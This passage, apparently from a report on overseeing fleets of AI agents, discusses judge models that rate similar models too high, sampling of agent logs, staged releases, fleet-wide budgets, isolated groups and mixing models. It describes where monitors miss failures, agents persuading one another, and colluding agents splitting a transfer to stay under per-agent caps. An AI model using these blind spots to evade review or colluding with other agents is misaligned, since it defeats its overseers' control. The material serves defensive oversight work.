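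Kim and colleagues ran a simpler judging experiment that shows how shared errors distort grades. For each company in the Helm data, they made the most accurate model the judge and graded all the other models against its answers. A wrong answer therefore counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses all 20 that the judge missed, and on 12 of those 20 it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge gives it a score of 72, though its true score is 60. A stronger model gets the same 80 right as the judge, plus 10 of the 20 that the judge missed. The judge marks those 10 answers wrong. If the stronger model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on six of the other 10, it scores 86, though its true score is 90.

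Kim and colleagues found both effects. Judges tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. A firm that used an automated reviewer to estimate its agents' failure rate could make the same error. In the first example, it would report 28% when the true rate was 40%. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers, which for a fleet would mean having people review some of the records.

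Both experiments used exam questions. A model that doesn't know the answer to an exam question can't easily judge someone else's answer. A reviewer of agent records can often see from a tool's output that something went wrong, so the effect might be smaller there. It could also be larger if a record contains an agent's persuasive explanation of its actions. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To prove it, they would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for that.

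### Reviewers that fail differently

An automated reviewer can catch an agent's errors even if both run on the same weights. Some errors are slips that the agent would not repeat on a second attempt. Others come from the information the agent had. If an agent quotes a price from an outdated list, a reviewer with the current list can catch the mistake. Many tasks are also easier to check than to carry out, since the reviewer has the outcome to work from and only one question to answer.

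The ledger experiments offer some evidence on agent records. On the SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, the same 12-billion-parameter model caught 6% of violations when it read full records and 60% when it read ledgers. When Nagarajan and colleagues told the model to list the relevant actions in the full record before deciding, they could no longer detect a difference between its performance with full records and with ledgers. But giving a reviewer more information can make it worse. Adding the complete action log to the ledger lowered the AUC on these rules from 0.78 to 0.69.

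These results show that instructions and information greatly affect what a model notices, but not that two reviewers with different instructions would miss different violations, which a firm needs if the second reviewer is to catch what the first misses.

Fixed rules are less likely than a second model to repeat a model's mistakes. A program that compares every payment with a list of approved accounts will flag an unknown account however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. It will also miss every failure that its rules don't describe, but it can still be more useful than a second model. If a model misses 10% of failures and a set of rules independently misses 40%, only 4% get past both. Replacing the rules with a second model that misses 10%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, would let 5.5% through. The rules could miss up to 55% of failures and still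 let through no more than the second model would.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested a reviewer in which a script extracted each tool call with its addresses, amounts and other identifiers, and a model read the result. On τ-bench rules against single actions, this reviewer had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for one that used ledgers written by a model. On rules that combined several facts, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing, partly because the script left out the user's messages. The comparison favoured the script, which could read some tool calls that the model writing the ledgers never saw. But the script's failures were easy to predict from its code, so a firm could send the rules that the script handles badly to a different reviewer.

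### Reading what the program passed

However a firm combines its automated reviewers, the records they flag can't show what they all missed. To find out, people have to read a random sample of the records that no reviewer flagged. They should read the originals without the scores, because a ledger may omit the evidence and they may assume nothing is wrong if they see a low score. Unlike planted errors, this sample can reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected.

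Suppose a fleet takes a million actions, and 1,000 of them are failures. The automated reviewer flags 10,000 actions and catches 900 of the failures, so the 990,000 unflagged actions contain the other 100, or one in 9,900. If people read 3,000 of the unflagged actions, they have a 74% chance of finding no failures. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of that size is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or 990 missed failures. The firm would know that its reviewer had caught 900 failures but could not rule out that it had missed more than half. People would have to read about 29,700 unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure, which would take nearly 2,500 hours.

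A better reviewer is harder to check in this way because it leaves fewer failures to find. If it missed only 10 of the 1,000, people would have to read about ten times as many unflagged actions to have the same chance of finding a missed failure.

The sample is much more useful against a common shock that affects both the agents and their reviewer. Suppose both run on the same company's model and receive the same faulty update. On ordinary days, 0.5% of actions fail and the reviewer misses 10% of those failures. On one day in a hundred, 30% fail and the reviewer misses 90%. The reviewer's long-run miss rate is then 40%, and about 85% of the failures it misses happen on the bad days. A firm that had measured the reviewer only on ordinary days would expect it to miss 10%.

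On a bad day, though, more than a quarter of the unflagged actions are failures. Someone who reads 20 at random will almost certainly find one, if they can recognise failures that the automated reviewer missed. The firm could also reduce the risk by updating the agents and the reviewer at different times, so that one faulty update can't affect both at once.

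## Sampling designs and limits on action that fit a fleet

Sampled review of a fleet has three limits. Failures can occur together, they can be too rare to detect with a sample of practical size, and they can do their harm before anyone reads the record. No single measure removes all three limits. A firm can change what its reviewers sample, restrict what agents may do before review, or change the fleet so that its agents have less in common.

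### Sampling by cause

Because copies of one model share a history, a firm can group their actions by possible causes of failure instead of by agent, and read some actions from every group. These causes could include the model version, the instructions, the tool and the type of trigger, such as a supplier's invoice or a web page.

Suppose a fleet takes a million actions a day under 15 sets of instructions. The firm has just rewritten one set, which governs 0.5% of the actions, and a fifth of the actions under it now fail, or 1,000 a day. If reviewers read 300 actions drawn at random from the whole fleet, they have a 26% chance of seeing at least one of these failures. If they instead read 20 actions from each set, the chance is about 99%. They would also know where to look next, because about four of the 20 actions under the rewritten instructions would be failures.

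Sorting answers by possible cause might have exposed the misrouted requests at Anthropic in 2025 much sooner. In the earlier example, reviewers marked 10% of normal answers and 30% of misrouted ones as poor, and needed about 16 months to notice the problem while it affected 0.8% of requests. If the records had shown which type of server handled each request, reviewers could have compared 100 answers from the wrong servers with 100 from the right ones, and the 20-point gap would have been more than three times its standard error. One person could have read those 200 answers in about two days, although somebody would first have had to suspect the servers.

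Reviewers can sort only by what the records contain. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security methods, recommends that every record include the versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy in use, along with the agent's tool calls and their outputs. It also suggests software that detects changes in the mix of tools agents call, which could reveal a trigger nobody had listed. If refunds rose from 2% of calls to 6% within an hour, reviewers could take their next sample from the refunds.

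Every change to a model, instruction or tool starts a new group with no review history. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents that modify themselves. If an agent changes during a trial, the firm should treat each version as a new candidate for approval, unless the firm has separately justified a procedure for continuous learning.

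Reviewing each change also gives the firm some evidence about future changes, which a large sample from one version can't provide. If the firm has reviewed 50 changes and found no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such changes introduce a fault its review would detect.

This takes a lot of reviewer time when changes are frequent. A firm that makes 50 changes a week and reads 300 actions after each one needs 1,250 hours of reading a week, or about 31 full-time reviewers. Reading only 20 actions after each change takes about 83 hours, but 20 clean actions rule out only failure rates above 14%. Combinations of causes are even harder to cover. Three model versions, ten sets of instructions and 20 tools make 600 combinations, and reading 20 actions from each would take 1,000 hours. Most firms would have to sample each cause separately, and might miss a fault that appears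 only when one version uses a particular tool.

Sampling by cause mainly helps with failures that occur together, and also with failures that are rare in the fleet but common in one group. It does not make a failure that occurs once in 100,000 actions in every group any easier to find. Reviewers also still read the records after the agents have acted.

### Weighting what reviewers find

Reviewers who read a larger share of some groups than of others can't simply add up the violations they find. Each one has to count in proportion to one over its chance of selection. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if action *i* broke a rule and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be the probability that the sample includes that action. The estimated number of violations is

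Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the actions in the sample. An action with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore stands for ten actions. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it is correct on average for any selection probabilities, as long as none of them is zero.

A firm with an automated reviewer can sample in two stages. The reviewer flags suspicious actions, and people then read a random sample of the flagged actions and another of the unflagged ones. For example, if the reviewer flags 10,000 of a million actions, people might read 1,000 from each group.

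| | Actions | Actions read | Violations found | Weight of each | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

The estimate is 500 violations. Someone who ignored the weights would see 50 violations in 2,000 actions and conclude that 2.5% of all actions, or 25,000, broke a rule.

The estimate is less reliable for the unflagged actions than for the flagged ones. The estimate of 500 violations among flagged actions has a standard error of about 65. The estimate of zero among unflagged actions comes from a sample of 1,000 with no violations. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or about 2,970 violations among all the unflagged actions. The firm therefore can't rule out that the program missed about six times as many violations as it flagged. A single violation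 in the unflagged sample would have added 990 to the total estimate, almost tripling it.

The firm could improve the estimate without reading more actions. If people read 500 flagged actions and 1,500 unflagged ones, the standard error for the flagged group would rise to about 95, but the upper bound for the unflagged group would fall to 1,980 if that sample contained no violations. If the firm mainly wanted to find violations and repair the damage, it should shift reading toward flagged actions instead, since reviewers find one violation in every 20 of them.

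Two-stage sampling helps with rare failures because reviewers spend much of their time where failures are more frequent, and the weights keep this from distorting the estimate. But the estimate describes only the period the log covers, so it can't predict a common shock or stop an action in time.

### Probes where records are thin

A firm that plans to give its agents a new job may have few relevant records to sample, because its existing logs mostly describe other situations. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes combining old records with a small number of test runs, called probes, that the auditor designs to fill the gaps.

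Their method estimates the average score of a new agent from the records of an older agent or a person. Like the method for estimating rare harmful answers, it uses importance weights. If the new agent would spend 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 2% of the records, each result recorded there counts five times. The weights become very large for situations the records barely cover, and no weight can make up for a situation missing from the records. Li and colleagues call such gaps audit blind spots.

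To choose the probes, the method minimises

Ψ = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)² / *q*(*s*, *a*),

where *d*(*s*, *a*) is how often the new agent would take action *a* in situation *s*, as a share of all its steps, and *q*(*s*, *a*) is the corresponding share in the records and probes combined. Ψ is 1 if the two sets of shares match exactly. It grows without limit if the data contain almost nothing about something the new agent often does. Under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs.

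For example, suppose a new agent divides its time equally between two situations, and 99% of the old records come from one of them. If we ignore differences between actions, Ψ is 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01, or about 25. If the auditor runs the new agent until its runs make up a tenth of the data, Ψ falls to 4.5. If the auditor instead uses all of those runs on the situation with few old records, Ψ falls to 2.6.

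An auditor can't always put an agent directly into the desired situation, because the agent may have to reach it through a series of steps. The method therefore considers only probes that the environment allows. It also has to learn how the environment responds, so it works in rounds (three in the experiments) and redesigns the probes after each one.

Li and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In Gridworld, an agent navigates around a wall on a grid of 15 squares. In LunarLander, an agent lands a simulated rocket. In the third, a trained driving program steers a car in a simulator that uses real traffic logs from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated score in one configuration of each setting. The true score was about 3 in Gridworld and 14 in LunarLander.

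| Setting | Old runs | Probes | Old records only | With random probes | With runs of the new agent | With designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 10 | 2.97 | 2.85 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 50 | 10.99 | 12.74 | 8.66 | 5.30 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

The advantage of designed probes over simply running the new agent varied by setting. In Gridworld, they helped most when the auditor could run only a few, and with 200 probes the two methods were about equally accurate. In LunarLander, with 2,000 old runs, the advantage grew with the number of probes. The typical error was 8.9 with ten designed probes and 10.5 with ten runs of the new agent. With 200 of each, it was 2.5 for designed probes and 7.6 for runs of the new agent. In the driving study, with 1,000 old runs, the advantage was largest at 50 probes and had almost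 disappeared at 200. With 500 old runs and 100 probes, running the new agent was slightly more accurate, though the difference was within the margin of error.

None of these agents was a language model. The method requires the probability of each action the new agent might take and a manageable list of situations. Li and colleagues used 15 squares in Gridworld, 160 groups of similar states in LunarLander and 40 in the driving study. A language-model agent's situation is a text record that may run to thousands of words, and it isn't obvious how to group such records. The method also estimates an average score, so it can help with rare situations but not with rare failures inside common ones. Li and colleagues leave the worst outcomes to future work. An auditor can at least run the probes before release, when a fault has not yet harmed any customers.

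### Releasing changes in stages

Better sampling can't reverse a payment that an agent has already made. To limit harm that happens before review, a firm has to restrict what agents can do in the meantime, and the simplest way is to roll out changes to a few agents first.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out four steps for adopting an update. The firm freezes the proposed version, audits it, runs it in a limited live trial (a "canary") and then makes it permanent. The firm can limit the share of requests the new version receives, the users it serves, the tools and data it can use, and its running time and budget. For an agent that only reads and summarises documents, limiting the share of requests may be enough. The trial also needs a stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it.

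*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a staged release of a conversational assistant. Its developers first replayed requests through the new system while the old one kept answering users. They then gave the new system a small share of live traffic, with immediate fallback to the old one, and expanded its use by region and language. Because they logged each component separately, they could restore the earlier version of a faulty component without withdrawing the others.

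Staging works well against a fault that is visible at once. Suppose an update makes 30% of actions fail in a fleet that takes a million actions a day, and the firm needs an hour to notice and reverse it. About 12,500 actions would fail in that hour if every agent received the update, but only about 125 if 1% of the fleet did. That 1% would still take more than 400 actions in the hour, and a reviewer would need to read only about 20 of them to notice a fault of that size.

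Firms sometimes release software in stages but apply configuration changes everywhere at once. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, did this until two outages in late 2025. According to InfoQ (2026), one disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the other affected roughly 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Both followed configuration changes that reached the whole network almost instantly. Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually, monitors the results and reverses faulty ones automatically. It also runs separate copies of one system for different groups of customers and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. That system went through more than 50 releases in one week, so staged releases can still be frequent.

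An agent's standing instructions are also a setting of this kind, so a firm should roll out most edits to them in stages. It may still want a faster route for emergency fixes, such as OpenAI's overnight edit to ChatGPT's instructions in April 2025.

Staging can miss a fault that is triggered only after the release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its June 2025 cloud outage. Google had begun releasing new code region by region on 29 May, but no region ran the faulty part during the release, because only a certain policy change could activate it. On 12 June someone made such a change, which contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. Ventrata, a customer, reproduced more of the report, in which Google says it would have caught the problem in staging if it had put the feature behind a flag, a switch that turns a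 feature on separately from installing it. Knight Capital's router failed in a similar way, since the old function on the eighth server caused no trouble until the new trading programme began.

An agent fleet could pass every stage of a release and then fail everywhere when a new type of invoice arrives. The firm can't anticipate every trigger, but it can reduce this risk by giving the trial group unusual inputs and by releasing shared data, as well as software, in stages.

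Staged release also depends on a measure that detects the fault. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group of users first, and they seemed to like it. Rare failures are also hard to catch in a small trial. If an update causes one failure in 100,000 actions, reviewers would have to read every action of a 1% trial group for 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Staging reduces the harm done before review and the number of agents a faulty change can reach at once, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to find.

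### A budget for the whole fleet

Limits on each agent may not limit the fleet. If 1,000 agents can each spend $50,000, together they can spend $50 million without any agent exceeding its limit. An aggregate budget is a cap on the fleet's total exposure, checked before each action.

Mohammadi proposes a version for actions that a firm can't fully undo. For each action, software that the agents can't alter adds the likely loss after any refund or cancellation to a running total. If the next action would take the total over the budget, the software refuses it or refers it to a person. The software reserves the amount before the agent acts, so two agents can't both spend the last $10,000 of the budget. It then confirms the amount if the action goes ahead and releases it if the agent cancels.

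Mohammadi tested the idea on a simulated fleet of 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often. The firm could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day of 1,000 time steps. The median order was about $15,000, and the firm could recover 75% of an order's value on average. On a calm day, the whole fleet would propose about 25 orders. In the simulation, a warning of rising prices made every agent 100 times as likely to buy for 50 steps, which added about 125 proposals.

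Each order counted against the budget at 52% of its price, because the unrecoverable loss would stay below that level 95% of the time. The table shows average losses as a multiple of the $250,000 limit. The automatic halt stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit.

| Control on 50 agents | Loss as a multiple of the fleet's limit |
|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | 2.4 |
| Automatic halt that observes losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |
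| Automatic halt that observes losses at once | 1.03 |
| Aggregate budget | 0.48 |

With only individual limits, the fleet exceeded its total limit in all 300 runs, although every order was within the rules. The halt overshot the limit even with instant observation because it responded to losses that had already happened. A delay of 50 steps, the same length as the buying surge, made the halt almost useless. With the budget, the fleet never exceeded the limit. Its losses ended near 0.48 of the limit because the average order lost 25% of its price but used up budget equal to 52% of its price (0.25/0.52 ≈ 0.48).

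Mohammadi then varied the fleet size but kept the limit at $250,000. Individual limits were enough for ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With the budget, losses stayed near 0.48 times the limit at every size. Losses under individual limits grew mostly because 20 times as many agents placed about 20 times as many orders. A firm that adds agents without lowering their individual limits would have the same problem.

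The budget also limited the total when colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below their individual caps. The caps let all of it through, while the budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were.

### The cost of a budget, and its weak point

A budget prevents losses by blocking work. In the simulation, it allowed all the routine orders placed before the surge but only 14% of the orders in the surge. Each surge order made sense for the agent that placed it, so blocking some of them would have cost the firm money. Once the surge had used up the budget, agents could buy almost nothing until the next period.

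A larger budget would block fewer actions but give less protection. When Mohammadi doubled it, losses exceeded the limit in up to 33% of runs. Dividing the budget worked better. When one group of agents misbehaved and all groups shared a budget, an innocent group completed only 48% of its work, compared with 89% when the misbehaving group had a separate cap. Letting a person approve up to 50 more actions per period restored 93% of the work after the surge and added $75,000 of exposure, which the system recorded as approved. But these approvals require someone's attention at the busiest time, when a tired approver would be least reliable.

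The budget's main weakness is that its prices can be wrong. When it charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the budget's records showed no sign of it. When it charged four times the correct amount, agents could execute only 5% of the value they proposed. Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side, because a firm will notice when its agents can't work.

Even accurate charges can fail to keep losses within the limit when those losses are correlated. The 52% charge assumes that recoveries on different orders are independent, but the event that makes every agent buy may also make suppliers less willing to take goods back. When Mohammadi reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25% during the surge, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the budget's records showed no breach. Each order lost an average of 75% of its price but was charged at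 only 52%, so a budget spent entirely during the surge would allow losses of about 1.44 times the limit (0.75/0.52).

Raising the charges when a surge begins would solve this only if the firm noticed the surge almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and with ten steps the higher charges made no difference. If the firm instead always charged the full price of every order, no failure to recover money could break the limit, but the same budget would cover only about half as many orders. Mohammadi regards pricing correlated losses as the main unsolved problem.

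Some harms are also hard to price. A firm can add up payments in dollars, but a disclosed medical record and a deleted database have no common unit, so the firm may need a separate budget for each. The study was a simulation with assumed prices, and nobody has yet shown how well a firm could set prices for real agents.

A budget limits harm that is done before anyone reviews it. It also caps the damage from failures that happen together, if the amount of budget each action uses up accounts for them. Brokerages already use firm-wide thresholds of this kind under the Market Access Rule. But a budget doesn't detect failures. An agent that occasionally sends a wrong payment could continue for years without exhausting its budget, so reviewers still have to look for rare failures.

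### Isolated groups

Staged release and budgets limit the damage from correlated failures without changing how the agents influence one another. A firm can also divide its fleet into groups that share no messages, credentials or tools, so a fault in one group can't spread to the rest.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much this helps against a fault that starts in one agent and spreads by contact. If each agent has *c* contacts on average, and the fault passes to each with probability *q*, an affected agent passes it to about β = *cq* others. Below a β of 1, the fault dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the fleet, where

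*S* = 1 − exp(−β*S*).

The equation sets the chance that an agent escapes the fault equal to the unaffected share of the fleet, 1 − *S*. In a large fleet, the number of affected contacts that pass the fault to a given agent has a Poisson distribution with mean β*S*, so the chance that none does is exp(−β*S*).

If β is 2, *S* is about 0.80, so an outbreak in a connected fleet of 10,000 agents would reach about 8,000. If the firm divides the fleet into *m* equal and isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one group stays there and reaches at most

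*S*(β)/*m*

of the fleet. With ten groups, that is 8%, or about 800 agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations of 4,000 agents, the results matched this formula closely with up to 16 groups, when the largest outbreak reached 5%.

This calculation assumes that the number of contacts per agent stays the same after the division. If the firm also halved that number, β would fall from 2 to 1 and large outbreaks would stop. Removing unnecessary contacts may therefore be more useful than adding groups, though agents that can't exchange results may do some work twice.

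The groups have to be isolated from each other on every route a fault can take. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which a faulty agent passes its fault to an average of 0.8 other agents through technical connections and 0.4 through persuasive messages. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but the total of 1.2 is enough for one that reaches 31% of the fleet. If messages alone had a β above 1 and could cross between groups, dividing the technical network would not stop an outbreak, however many groups there were. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but a shared internal service connected about 1,200 of them.

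A firm can also make agents less likely to act on one another's messages by labelling every message with its origin and ensuring that a request from another agent never carries a user's authority. The agents' instructions can also affect how readily they follow others. Nagaraj and Lee cite experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models relied on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. The models also followed the crowd less often than the professionals did, but when the researchers told them to maximise profit, they followed it more where doing so was profitable.

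Isolating groups stops a fault from spreading between them, but it doesn't stop a common shock, which reaches every group directly. The formula *S*(β)/*m* assumes that the fault starts in one group. If all ten groups install the same faulty update at noon, all ten have the fault. An attacker who compromises an agent in every group gets the same result. To protect against shocks, the groups must also receive changes at different times, as Cloudflare's customer groups do when it updates them in turn.

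Isolated groups therefore address one way failures become correlated. They also leave more of the fleet unharmed if review is slow, but they don't help reviewers find rare failures.

### Mixing models

Running a fleet on several models makes its worst days less frequent and less severe, but it doesn't reduce the total number of failures. In the all-or-nothing fleet described earlier, all 10,000 agents failed together on one day in a hundred. Suppose the firm moved half of them to a second model that had bad days just as often but independently. The whole fleet would then fail on only about one day in 10,000, and half of it would fail on about one day in 50. The average would remain 100 failures a day.

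The two models' bad days are unlikely to be independent, since different models often give the same wrong answers and would read the same misleading documents. If the correlation between their bad days were 0.5, the whole fleet would fail on about one day in 200, only half as often as before. Nobody knows the true correlation, because the studies of cross-model agreement measured shared wrong answers and similar decisions, not how often two models have a bad day on the same day.

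The second model may also be worse. If the best model fails on 1% of ordinary actions and the second on 2%, moving 500,000 of a fleet's million daily actions to the second adds 5,000 failures a day. A firm might accept this if a fleet-wide failure could bankrupt it, but not if the failures it fears most are small and frequent.

Each model also needs its own testing. Instructions that work for one may not work for another, and every update to either model requires a staged release and fresh review. Reviewers who read 3,000 actions a day from one model could read only 1,500 from each of two, so a sample with no failures would bound each model's failure rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A firm close to its review-load threshold would have to hire reviewers or run fewer agents.

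A second model may do more to stop technical attacks than to stop deceptive messages. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attack written for one system often fails on another, which lowers β. A deceptive message exploits the task rather than the system by persuading the agent to act, and they see no reason why it would fail on a different model.

Mixing models therefore helps only with failures that happen together, mainly those caused by one company's weights or updates. A firm could avoid the extra everyday failures by running most agents on its best model and keeping a second, fully tested model in reserve. If the first model received a faulty update, the firm could switch to the second instead of shutting down, but only after someone had detected the fault.
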